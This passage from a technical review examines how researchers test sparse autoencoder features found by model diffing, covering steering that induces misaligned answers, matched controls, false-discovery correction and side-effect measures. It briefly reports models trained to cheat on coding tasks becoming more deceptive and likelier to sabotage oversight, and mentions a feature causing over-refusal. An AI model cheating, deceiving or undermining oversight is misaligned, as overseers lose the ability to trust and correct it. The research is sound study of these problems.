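At each strength, the model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, for a total of 240 responses. A language model graded each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so one such response adds 0.42 percentage points to the misalignment rate. For each feature, the team reported the highest misalignment rate among the strengths that stayed within OpenAI's 10% limit on incoherent responses.

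Of the 126 features, 25 produced misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, made 62.08% of responses misaligned (149 of 240). Fine-tuning on harmful answers had made at most 35.00% misaligned, and benign fine-tuning at most 0.42% (one response).

To test whether any strengthened feature would have worked, the team also steered with 50 features per model chosen at random from the same pool of 200. The table gives the average of the features' best rates for the three models with reported figures.

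| Model | Features selected by meaning | Random features from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

An average of 0.06% over 50 features corresponds to about seven misaligned responses out of 12,000. Across the three models, the selected features averaged 3.27 points more than the random ones (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 4.70). A permutation test shuffled the labels "selected" and "random" among each model's features and recalculated the difference. If meaning did not matter, the real difference should be typical of the shuffled ones, but fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 gave a difference as large.

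This is good evidence that meaning matters within the shifted pool, because neither steering in general nor a feature having been strengthened by fine-tuning can explain the gap. The comparison slightly favours the selected features, since the team tried extra steering strengths on promising ones, giving them more chances to score highly, but this is unlikely to account for differences this large.

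The experiment leaves out features of similar meaning that fine-tuning did not strengthen. A full comparison would have four groups.

| | Strengthened by harmful training | Not strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Label suggests misalignment | 2.22% to 4.63% | Not tested |
| Random feature | 0.06% to 0.20% | Not tested |

If steering with unshifted features for villains or manipulation worked equally well, the result would show that such features can control a model, but not that model diffing is good at finding the features responsible for the change. A researcher could have found equally effective features by searching the dictionary's labels. To test how much the shift matters, a study would need to match each selected feature with an unshifted one of similar meaning and steer with both.

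The size of the shift seems to matter little. Across all four models, a feature's rank by shift did not correlate with its effect in steering. The Gemma 3 feature with the strongest effect ranked only 87th, 120th and 92nd by shift in the three domains. Steering with another Gemma 3 feature, for advocacy of lethal force, made 12.5% of responses misaligned, even though the feature ranked 200th in law and 4,063rd in medicine and had a negative $\delta_j$ in security.

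Firing rate did not predict the effect either, with a correlation of 0.17 among 23 features that produced misalignment. With so few features, only a correlation above about 0.4 would have been statistically significant. The sample also left out the features that failed to produce misalignment, so the result does not justify ignoring firing rate when choosing controls.

The team used random features as a control when testing whether steering could produce misalignment, but not when subtracting features from the misaligned models to reduce it. In the Gemma 3 model trained on harmful medical advice, subtracting each of nine features that had produced misalignment lowered the misalignment rate from 35.00% to between 4.17% and 29.17%. Since all nine had some effect, a comparison with random features would have shown how much of the reduction was specific to them.

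### Why a large shift need not mean a large effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example of how an activation can track a behaviour without influencing it. Two coordinates of the activation always have the same value on natural text, but the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly on that text, but steering along it doesn't change the output because the second coordinate stays the same.

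They prove more generally that natural prompts can show how the output responds to combinations of activations only if those combinations occur on the prompts. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction outside that range, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This limit applies to correlations, differences between average activations and the coefficients of a linear probe. In their experiments, almost all of the typical steering vector lay outside the observed range.

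Gradients, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing used in their attribution method, solve much of this problem. Guo and colleagues tested gradient-based estimates on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When ablating a single feature had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below chance partly because the researchers counted predictions of no change as wrong.

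In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

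These experiments did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, but the theorem could still explain the persona result, since a difference in average activation is one of the scores it covers. The gradient estimates were also badly wrong for most features when Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation.

### An effect that was real but not specific

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows that a feature can beat several controls and still fail to support its explanation. The paper audits a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on simulated records of ordinary employees' working days. Each new day's anomaly score is the model's average prediction loss on that day's records, so days the model predicts poorly look suspicious.

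To explain the scores, Angdembay trained a difference SAE on the changes fine-tuning had made at one layer. The explanation was the five features most active on "incident days", when a simulated employee misused their access, relative to other employees' days. The obvious interpretation is that these features represent insider behaviour.

The choice of features depended heavily on the comparison group. In a separate dataset with five insiders, the original five features were active on only 14 of 73 held-out incident days, all from two people. When Angdembay compared each person's incident days with their own normal days and weighted every person equally, most of the selected features changed. The new features were active on 39 of the 73 days, including days from all five people, but one person still accounted for 78% to 94% of the difference used to select them.

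Angdembay then removed the five original features from the main model and measured the loss on the parts of each record that describe behaviour. The results are in millinats per token, or thousandths of the usual unit of cross-entropy loss. The active control removed five other features that are often active but hardly more so on incident days.

| Comparison | Difference in loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
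| Removal against no intervention, incident days | +4.41 | 1.81 to 7.28 |
| Removal against a random direction of equal length, incident days | +5.53 | 2.89 to 8.63 |
| Removal against the active control, incident days | +4.28 | 1.71 to 7.18 |
| Effect over the active control, incident days minus matched normal days | −4.60 | −9.43 to −0.62 |

A rise of 4.28 millinats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.4%. The effect is small, but it exceeds that of both controls, so the model does use these features to predict behaviour. The last row tests whether it uses them more on incident days, by comparing the excess effects on the two kinds of day:

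$$E_{\text{excess}}(\text{incident}) - E_{\text{excess}}(\text{normal}).$$

If a feature represents insider behaviour, removing it should do more damage on incident days than on other days, which would give a positive value. The value was negative, so removing the features did no extra damage on incident days. Many tests of fine-tuned models need the same comparison. If removing a "deception" feature makes a model worse at deceptive and honest answers alike, the feature affects the model's performance, but the result does not support the label.

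Angdembay also found that the active control edited 7,394 tokens, only 68 of which were among the 15,775 where the five tested features were active. It therefore tested removing other common features, mostly elsewhere in the text. The random direction acted where the tested features were active, but it strengthened them on 7,499 tokens and almost eliminated them on 570, so comparing against either control does not isolate the effect of removing the five features.

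### The preserving control and the tipping radius

A more precise control would disturb the activation in almost the same way as the removal while leaving the tested features unchanged. Angdembay calls this a preserving control. At each token, it is the edit closest to the removal that meets three conditions:

- The tested features keep their original encoder readings.
- The other active features get the values they would have after the removal.
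- The edit is no longer than the removal.

The contrast $\theta$ is the rise in loss after the removal minus the rise after the control. It should show how much of the rise in loss comes from the tested features. But "closest" depends on how the researcher measures distance. One standard measure weights every coordinate of the activation equally, and another scales each coordinate by its typical variation.

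In an invented example with two coordinates, removing a feature changes the activation by $(-2, -1)$. The feature's encoder adds the two coordinates, so the control's coordinates must sum to zero. The loss rises by 3 for each unit the first coordinate falls and by 1 for each unit the second rises, so the removal raises the loss by $6 - 1 = 5$. Each choice of weights gives a different closest edit.

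| Weight on the second coordinate, relative to the first | Control edit | Rise in loss after the control | Contrast $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(-0.50, 0.50)$ | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | $(0.40, -0.40)$ | −1.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.37 | $(-1.19, 1.19)$ | 4.8 | 0.2 |

All three controls preserve the feature, yet the feature's apparent effect ranges from 6.6 to almost nothing. The tipping radius measures how far the weights must move before the effect disappears:

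$$r^* = \frac{2\,|\theta|}{\lVert c \rVert_1}.$$

Here $c$ lists how fast $\theta$ changes with the logarithm of each coordinate's weight, and $\lVert c \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the example, starting from equal weights, $c = (-3, 3)$ and $\theta = 3$, so $r^* = 2 \times 3/6 = 1$. An $r^*$ of 1 corresponds to changing the relative weight of the two coordinates by a factor of $e^1 \approx 2.7$, which gives the weight of 0.37 in the last row. The contrast there is 0.2 instead of zero because the formula is exact only when $\theta$ changes at a constant rate.

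Angdembay measured the tipping radius in 34 runs on seven language models, as a share of the distance between the two standard choices of weights. In 33 runs, moving the weights by at most 18% of that distance in the most damaging direction removed at least 58% of the contrast or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually moved the contrast by no more than 11%, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the weakness.

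Random changes don't reveal this sensitivity because it is spread over many coordinates. The damaging change adjusts every coordinate in the direction that reduces the contrast, so the small effects add up, whereas in a random change most of them cancel. If the sensitivity is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, a typical random change has only $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 3%, of the damaging change's effect.

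The result is a worst case, and a researcher would need to know the outcome to find the damaging weights. Switching between the two standard choices never reversed the contrast in the main runs and usually changed its size by 1% to 46%. The apparent fragility also depends on how the change in weights is measured. By Euclidean distance between the logarithms of the weights, the damaging choice was sometimes farther away than the other standard choice. Researchers should fix the distance measure before seeing the results, since choosing it afterwards could let them make an effect vanish.

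The evidence is weakest for the fine-tuned detectors, which are the most relevant to model diffing. Each of the 34 runs used both standard choices of weights, giving 68 tests. Allowing for sampling error, the damaging change erased the contrast in 52 of them. Fifty of these came from public models that Angdembay had not fine-tuned, and two came from the exploratory Qwen3-8B detector. The other 14 detector tests were inconclusive because their confidence intervals were too wide. The one run outside the 33 was also a detector, based on Gemma 3 1B. Moving the weights by 74% and 93% of the distance removed only 4% and 61% of its small contrast, respectively. For a Llama 3.2 1B detector, which is not among the 34 runs, Angdembay could build valid controls for only 3 of 600 records.

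### Choosing the best of many candidates

Even a well-matched control can mislead if the researcher tests many features and reports the best. Suppose 30 features all have a true misalignment rate of 2%, and a study estimates each rate from 240 responses. Chance alone will usually give the highest of them a measured rate of about 4%, or above 5% if there are 1,000 such features. The best feature's score therefore tends to overstate its effect, and comparing it with an average control makes this worse. A study that reports the best of 30 candidates should compare it with the best of 30 controls.

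The choice of steering strength has the same effect, since the best of ten strengths will look better than one chosen in advance. Vetter and colleagues chose each feature's best strength on the same 240 responses they used to report its rate. This hardly matters for a rate of 62%, but it could matter for a feature that barely passes a 5% threshold.

In an earlier analysis for the insider-threat audit, Angdembay replaced the five features' values on an incident day with values from another employee's day. The results from the best donor suggested that innocent employees' values "repaired" the model's predictions. That finding disappeared when Angdembay averaged over all eligible donors instead of selecting the best one. Innocent donors then raised the loss more than incident donors did. After subtracting the same comparison for the active control, the difference was 1.41 to 2.05 millinats,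 depending on how the study matched donors.

As with labels, the usual remedy is held-out data. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a three-way split, with 60% of the text for training the SAE, 20% for scoring features and 20% for the causal test. In a steering study, new responses to the same questions remove only part of the bias, because a feature may suit the eight questions used to select it. Confirmation therefore also needs new questions.

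A separate test set can still leak into earlier steps. The insider-threat audit selected features on 35 people and confirmed them on 35 others, but the SAE had already been trained on records from both groups. Angdembay therefore does not treat the confirmation group as completely untouched.

A held-out set also cannot repair a selection score that favours the wrong features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives the example of a score that divides a token's frequency when the feature is active by its overall frequency. Suppose that a feature is active on 10 of a million tokens, including both occurrences of a rare word. Its score is

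$$\frac{2/10}{2/1{,}000{,}000} = 100{,}000.$$

If the word occurred ten times and the feature was active on exactly those ten tokens, the score would also be 100,000, even though the feature would be right every time instead of 20% of the time. When a feature is active on every occurrence of its word, the score depends only on how rarely the feature is active.

### Controlling false discoveries

When a study tests many features and accepts several, researchers can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted features that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $k$ for which

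$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q,$$

where $q$ is the chosen limit. It then accepts the first $k$ features. With five p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.030, 0.035 and 0.200 and a limit of 5%, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts four features. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery, requires every p-value to be at most 0.01 and accepts two. Guo and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg separately to each task when they selected features by their activations.

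*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that neither reading examples nor testing interventions one at a time controls the false discovery rate. It proposes Model-X knockoffs, a method in which the researcher creates an artificial copy of each feature. The copy has the same statistical relationships with the other features but carries no additional information about the behaviour. If a real feature predicts the behaviour no better than its copy, its association is probably spurious.

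The method subtracts each copy's importance from that of the real feature to obtain a score $W_j$, then finds the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

A useless feature is as likely to do worse than its copy as better, so the number of large negative scores estimates the number of false positives. If 60 features score above $t$ and five score below $-t$, the estimated false discovery rate is $(5 + 1)/60$, or 10%, because the method adds one to the count of negative scores. This limits false discoveries about which features predict a behaviour but, as Guo and colleagues note, does not test what happens when a researcher changes those features.

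For a causal test, the matched controls can supply the p-values. If $b$ of $B$ controls have an effect at least as large as the candidate's, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048. That is low enough for one feature chosen in advance, but not for the best of many. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 30 candidates at the 5% level, a feature would have to be tested against at least 599 controls and beat them all. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, 59 controls would be enough if ten of the 30 candidates beat every control.

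Running this many controls takes a long time. One steering run of 240 responses took Vetter and colleagues 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models and three to five hours on Gemma 3 27B. Sharing a pool of controls reduces the work, because the same random features can serve every candidate in a model at a given relative strength. Vetter and colleagues' 50 random features already give a rough background rate. The averages for Gemma 2 and Llama are so low that none of the 50 can have reached 5% misalignment in either model. The true share of such features in the pool they were drawn from could still be about 6%, equivalent to about two of the 39 Gemma 2 candidates.

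## Side effects on fluency and unrelated behaviour

When a feature has a larger effect than its matched controls, the effect depends on the feature's direction, but the intervention may also have changed much of the model's other behaviour. If steering makes a third of a model's answers malicious and another third unreadable, the malice may be just another result of general damage to the model. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) defends steering with SAE features but still calls it "controlled damage".

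Three kinds of damage need separate measurements because each can occur without the others. The text can break down into loops or nonsense. The model can write fluently but lose a general ability, such as arithmetic. It can also stay fluent and capable but change a behaviour unrelated to the feature's label, for example by mentioning consciousness in a soup recipe.

### What each measure catches and misses

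| Measure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds improbable | Repetitive text, which is easy to predict |
| Repetition detectors | Loops of words or characters | Recycled phrases and invented words |
| Graded coherence | Answers that make no sense to the grader | Fluent errors |
| Capability benchmarks | Lost knowledge or reasoning | Broken long answers, if the questions are multiple-choice |
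| Instruction-following on neutral prompts | Ignored requests and intrusions of the steered concept | Harm on kinds of request outside the test set |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a scoring model. It is the exponential of that model's cross-entropy loss $L$ on the text:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}.$$

A perplexity of 10 means the scoring model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 as the scoring model and also counted how many three- and four-token sequences recurred. They steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language on a random share of tokens, and both perplexity and repetition rose with that share. Much of this loss of fluency was avoidable. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering all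 of them. The repetition scores probably understate the damage, because the team also applied a repetition penalty.

Damaged text can also have low perplexity. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used the unsteered model to score steered text from Qwen3 1.7B. Amplifying one feature made the model write isolated words between commas, such as "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The loss was 0.41, close to the normal 0.33, because the pattern is easy to continue. Another feature made the model write in a contemplative voice, and the loss rose to 6.8 times its normal value. A limit on perplexity would have accepted the broken text and rejected the contemplative text, although the contemplative text was also flawed because most of it repeated its own phrases.

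Repetition detectors can miss a drop in lexical diversity, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A typical detector flags a response that has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times in a row. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three features together, this detector flagged none of the answers to practical questions. They therefore also measured lexical diversity and found that it had fallen to 0.35 times that of the unsteered model.

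A language model that grades coherence can detect more kinds of nonsense, but its scores depend on its instructions. Wang and colleagues' grader counts satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, so steering with a satire feature could reach a limit on incoherence while the model still writes well. Grading errors also affect scores for the target behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly discussed the steered topic but received a score of zero for it.

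None of these measures detects a change in unrelated behaviour if the text stays fluent. In Llama 3.1 8B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature linked to descriptions of AI capabilities. Between 50% and 80% of the model's answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres then contained words such as "consciousness" and "intelligence". The repetition detector flagged nothing, and lexical diversity was slightly higher than normal.

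Neutral instructions can expose such changes. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find features for given concepts in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. A grader then gave the steered responses separate ratings from 0 to 4 for the target concept and for how well they still followed the instruction. Two features for Portuguese scored similarly on the target concept, at 88.75 and 84.38 out of 100, but their average ratings for following instructions were 3.5 and 3.1. Asked for a four-line poem, the model wrote four lines of Portuguese with one feature and eleven repetitive lines with the other. In a test on property listings, the agents chose between a narrow feature and a broader one. The broader feature had the stronger target effect, but 52.5% of its responses were degenerate, compared with 32.5% for the narrow feature.

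### The 10% ceiling on incoherence

Because stronger steering usually increases both the effect and the damage, researchers need a rule for choosing the strength. For Wang and colleagues, it is the strongest dose with an incoherence rate $I$ of at most 10%:

$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha : I(\alpha) \le 0.10\}.$$

Vetter and colleagues use the same ceiling but choose the strength with the highest misalignment rate below it. The two rules give different results when the effect peaks and then declines before incoherence reaches 10%.

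The ceiling lets researchers compare features at a similar level of damage, but the features' ranking can depend on where they set the ceiling. In this invented example, researchers test two features at four strengths.

| Strength | Feature A: malicious | Feature A: incoherent | Feature B: malicious | Feature B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 5% | 15% | 7% |
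| 0.4 | 28% | 9% | 34% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 18% | 41% | 24% |

With a 10% ceiling on incoherence, feature A qualifies at a strength of 0.4 and scores 28% on the target effect, while feature B qualifies only at 0.3 and scores 15%. With a 15% ceiling, both qualify at 0.4, and B scores 34% to A's 28%. Most of the gap at the 10% ceiling comes from the wide spacing of the tested strengths. If B's incoherence and score both rise linearly between 0.3 and 0.4, B reaches 10% incoherence at about 0.36, where it would score about 26%. Plotting the target effect against incoherence for each feature avoids relying on a single ceiling.

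Sampling error also matters when a feature's incoherence rate is near the ceiling. In a test with 240 responses, a feature with a true rate of 11% would pass about one time in three.

The rule also counts incoherence that was present before steering. Among the models that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on good answers, the initial rate ranged from 0.83% to 7.50%, so steering could add much more incoherence to some than to others before breaking the rule. Five of their twelve misaligned models were already above 10%. A feature that suppressed misalignment in one of those five without affecting its coherence would fail the rule. Limiting the increase over the unsteered model would be fairer, if the study also reports the total.

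The 10% limit is a convention. Wang and colleagues used a stricter 5% limit when selecting models from a reinforcement-learning run, and a 15% limit on a looser definition of incoherence. These limits cover only incoherent text, so a feature can pass while seriously reducing the model's abilities.

### Whether incoherent responses stay in the denominator

Suppose that a model gives $N$ responses, of which $i$ are incoherent and $m$ are coherent and misaligned. A study can report either of two misalignment rates:

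$$r_{\text{kept}} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad r_{\text{excluded}} = \frac{m}{N - i}.$$

Vetter and colleagues include incoherent responses in the denominator of their misalignment rate. Wang and colleagues replace incoherent responses with new samples, so their score covers only coherent responses. Two of the models that Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful security advice, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, each gave 65 misaligned responses out of 240, a rate of 27.1%. But 43 of Llama's responses were incoherent, compared with nine of Gemma's. Excluding incoherent responses would raise Llama's rate to 33.0% and Gemma's to 28.1%.

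If the share of incoherent responses is below the 10% ceiling, excluding them raises the misalignment rate by a factor of at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. Above the ceiling, excluding them can change a conclusion. For example, if 60 of 100 steered responses are incoherent and 20 of the other 40 are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 20% among all responses and 50% among coherent ones.

Counting incoherent responses is especially misleading when a feature is supposed to suppress a behaviour. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 30 malicious responses out of 100, and steering turns half of all responses into nonsense at random. The number of malicious responses falls to 15, so steering appears to have halved the behaviour, but the rate among the 50 coherent responses is still 30%.

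Excluding incoherent responses corrects for steering that garbles all responses equally often, but not for steering that garbles malicious ones more often. If steering garbles 20 of the 30 malicious responses and 30 of the 70 others, the malicious share of coherent responses falls from 30% to 20%, although no malicious answer has been replaced with a good one. Excluding incoherent responses also gives less weight to the prompts on which the model breaks most often. Resampling each prompt until it has the same number of coherent responses avoids this, unless the model almost never answers a prompt coherently. It is safest to report all three counts: misaligned, incoherent, and coherent without misalignment.

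### A target effect without the most damage

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study of three features shows why steering's target effect and its side effects need separate measurements. They used the chat version of Qwen3 1.7B, which often turns to philosophy of mind when asked an open question, such as what fascinates it. The features responded to philosophy of mind, statements that the model is only an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. They steered against all three features at once while the model answered three open questions and three practical ones, 12 times each.

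Some responses kept the layout of a recipe or a set of instructions but filled it with invented placeholder codes. One soup recipe was for "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". A detector for these codes flagged 7 of the 72 responses. The intervention was large, because the combined steering vector had a length of about 955, while the model's activations during writing had an average length of about 840.

The researchers chose five other triples of features from the same dictionary as controls. These features were active on the practical prompts but not specific to the philosophical style. Each triple's combined vector was almost as long as that of the original triple, and its three directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. The researchers fixed the selection criteria before the run.

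| Triple | Placeholder codes | Flagged by the repetition detector | Lexical diversity, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Control 1 | 0 of 72 | 27.8% | 0.30 |
| Control 2 | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.77 |
| Control 3 | 0 of 72 | 15.3% | 0.69 |
| Control 4 | 0 of 72 | 54.2% | 1.17 |
| Control 5 | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.39 |

By the repetition detector, all five controls damaged the text more than the selected triple did, and two of them also reduced diversity more. None of the controls produced the codes. Measuring only general damage would have made the selected triple seem the mildest of the six, while counting only codes would have missed the damage the controls did. Lexical diversity can also miss damage, since the fourth control's text was more varied than normal even though the detector flagged more than half of it.

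The placeholder pattern is therefore not a general result of removing any three features of this kind. But the detector looks for codes that appear in the selected triple's output, such as "Vc." followed by a number, so it could have missed an equally distinctive effect from another triple. There were also only seven cases, four of them from the recipe prompt. For comparison, the detector flagged 6 of 2,400 responses steered along random directions, and three of those contained only ordinary abbreviations in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)".

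The study did not test whether fine-tuning produced the features. It steered only chat models, and its one comparison with a base model was a word count. The word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base Qwen model's answers to open questions and in 34% of the chat model's. The two models received prompts in different formats, which could account for some of the difference.

### AxBench and the comparison with simpler directions

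Another approach combines the target effect and the damage in one score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, asked a language model to rate each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), its relevance to the instruction ($i$) and its fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

or zero if any of the ratings is zero. A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. One that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This prevents a strong target effect from compensating for ruined text. But a feature that does nothing also scores 0, so the three ratings are still needed to find out what went wrong.

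Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For every concept they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best using half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. Steering with SAE features scored 0.165 on average. Steering with a much simpler direction, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, scored 0.239. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored 0.894. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

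The simpler direction had an advantage because it used 144 labelled examples for each concept. The SAE features came with automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues admit often describe single words and miss broader ideas. They also used the labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept. This greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They reran the test on Gemma 2 9B with only high-output-score features. The output score measures how strongly amplifying a feature promotes its characteristic words.

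| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between averages, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with the strictest filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

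The filtered features score about three times as high as in the original benchmark, but the filter explains only part of this. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without a filter, they already saw three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 and 29% of it at layer 20. They suggest that the unfiltered scores may differ from the original ones because of a different sample of instructions or an unstable grader, and either would make small differences on AxBench hard to trust. The filter also removes concepts whose features steer badly, whereas the other methods are scored on all concepts.

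Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features by matching them to the topic tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and chose a steering strength for each feature. For several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. However, easier concepts do not fully explain the improvement, because the gap between prompting and steering in the concept rating almost closed. Jørgensen and Hansen believe that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so choosing a strength for each feature is unlikely to explain the improvement.

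The replies make SAE steering hard to dismiss in general, but none of this work tested features that had changed in fine-tuning. Its main lesson for model diffing is that the direction given by a difference between averages is an easy-to-compute baseline for a candidate feature. If that direction produces the fine-tuned behaviour with less damage than the feature does, the feature may still describe part of the change, but successful steering is no longer a reason to prefer it.

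### How an average hides a narrow harm

Suppose a benchmark has 50 subjects with 100 questions each, and a model answers 70% correctly in every subject. If ablating a feature reduces the model's accuracy in one subject to 30%, the overall score falls by only 0.8 points. The standard error of the overall score is about 0.65 points, so that drop could easily be noise. Within the subject, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so the 40-point drop is easy to detect.

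When Du and colleagues removed the arithmetic features from a maths model, it kept almost all of its accuracy on MMLU and logic questions. Behaviour scores can also miss serious failures. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it scored only 7% for misalignment. That score came from a few kinds of prompt, and the failures included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. They also trained models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. These models showed no broad misalignment but were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

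Steering can cause equally narrow harms. In the steering-grid study, the overall rate of placeholder codes was 9.7%, but it was 33% on the recipe prompt and zero on the question about car engines. The engine answers instead repeated phrases such as "high-pressure". In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, a model steered with a feature meant to represent clinical symptoms gave a rambling medical history when asked to introduce itself.

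Tests for side effects are most informative on behaviour close to what the feature's label describes. A feature that controls refusal of harmful requests is more likely to affect responses to harmless requests about dangerous subjects than answers to geography questions. The next section includes a recovered feature that caused this kind of over-refusal.

### A minimal set of side-effect tests

Detecting all three kinds of damage requires more than one measure, but a small set can cover the gaps described above. Each test should use the same steering strength as the main experiment and include the unsteered model and a matched control.

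| Test | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Incoherence rate at several strengths | Shows whether the result depends on one ceiling |
| Counts of misaligned, incoherent and other responses | Lets readers calculate the rate with either denominator |
| Repetition and lexical diversity, relative to the unsteered model | Each detects broken text that the other misses |
| Blind reading of a sample of responses | Finds kinds of damage that no detector was designed for |
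| Neutral instructions with checkable limits, such as a four-line poem | Shows whether the model still does what users ask |
| Knowledge and reasoning questions with written answers, scored by subject | Detects lost ability, including in long answers and single subjects |
| Harmless prompts that resemble the target behaviour | Tests where an unwanted change is most likely |
| A few unrelated behaviours, such as honesty and refusal | Detects fluent changes that capability tests ignore |
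| Results for each prompt, including the worst | Prevents one badly affected prompt from disappearing in the average |

A small sample of responses can miss rare side effects. If none of $n$ independent responses shows a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A hundred harmless requests with no refusals are therefore compatible with a refusal rate of 3%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests with no refusals. Repeated answers to the same few prompts are weaker evidence, because they reveal little about how the model would respond to other prompts.

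## How the checks perform when the planted change is known

The tests in the previous sections can be wrong. A steering test may miss a real effect, and a selectivity score may rise even when a feature has not become more selective. Such errors are hard to notice on an ordinary fine-tuned model because nobody knows which features the method should find. Researchers therefore try their methods on models where they do know. In a toy model, they build in the concepts and can compare every dictionary feature with them. In a model organism, they plant a behaviour and check whether the method finds it. They can also compare a model with an identical copy of itself, where any difference the method finds is a false positive.

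*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six common SAE scores, two of which rely on ablation. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It ablates the features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It then ablates the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

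With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made a dictionary worse. On synthetic data with known concepts, SCR with many ablated features was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. Both scores could also be noisy. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five results, two single runs have to differ by about

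$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with 50 ablated features, that was 0.083, while the average score was only 0.094. The most dependable score, which trains simple classifiers on 113 datasets, needed a difference of less than 0.01. These scores rate whole dictionaries instead of single candidates, but they show that a sensible-looking ablation test can point the wrong way.

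An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without recovering the directions that generated them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features. Three SAE designs, including BatchTopK, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings, so the task was hard but possible.

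### Causal tests in a toy model

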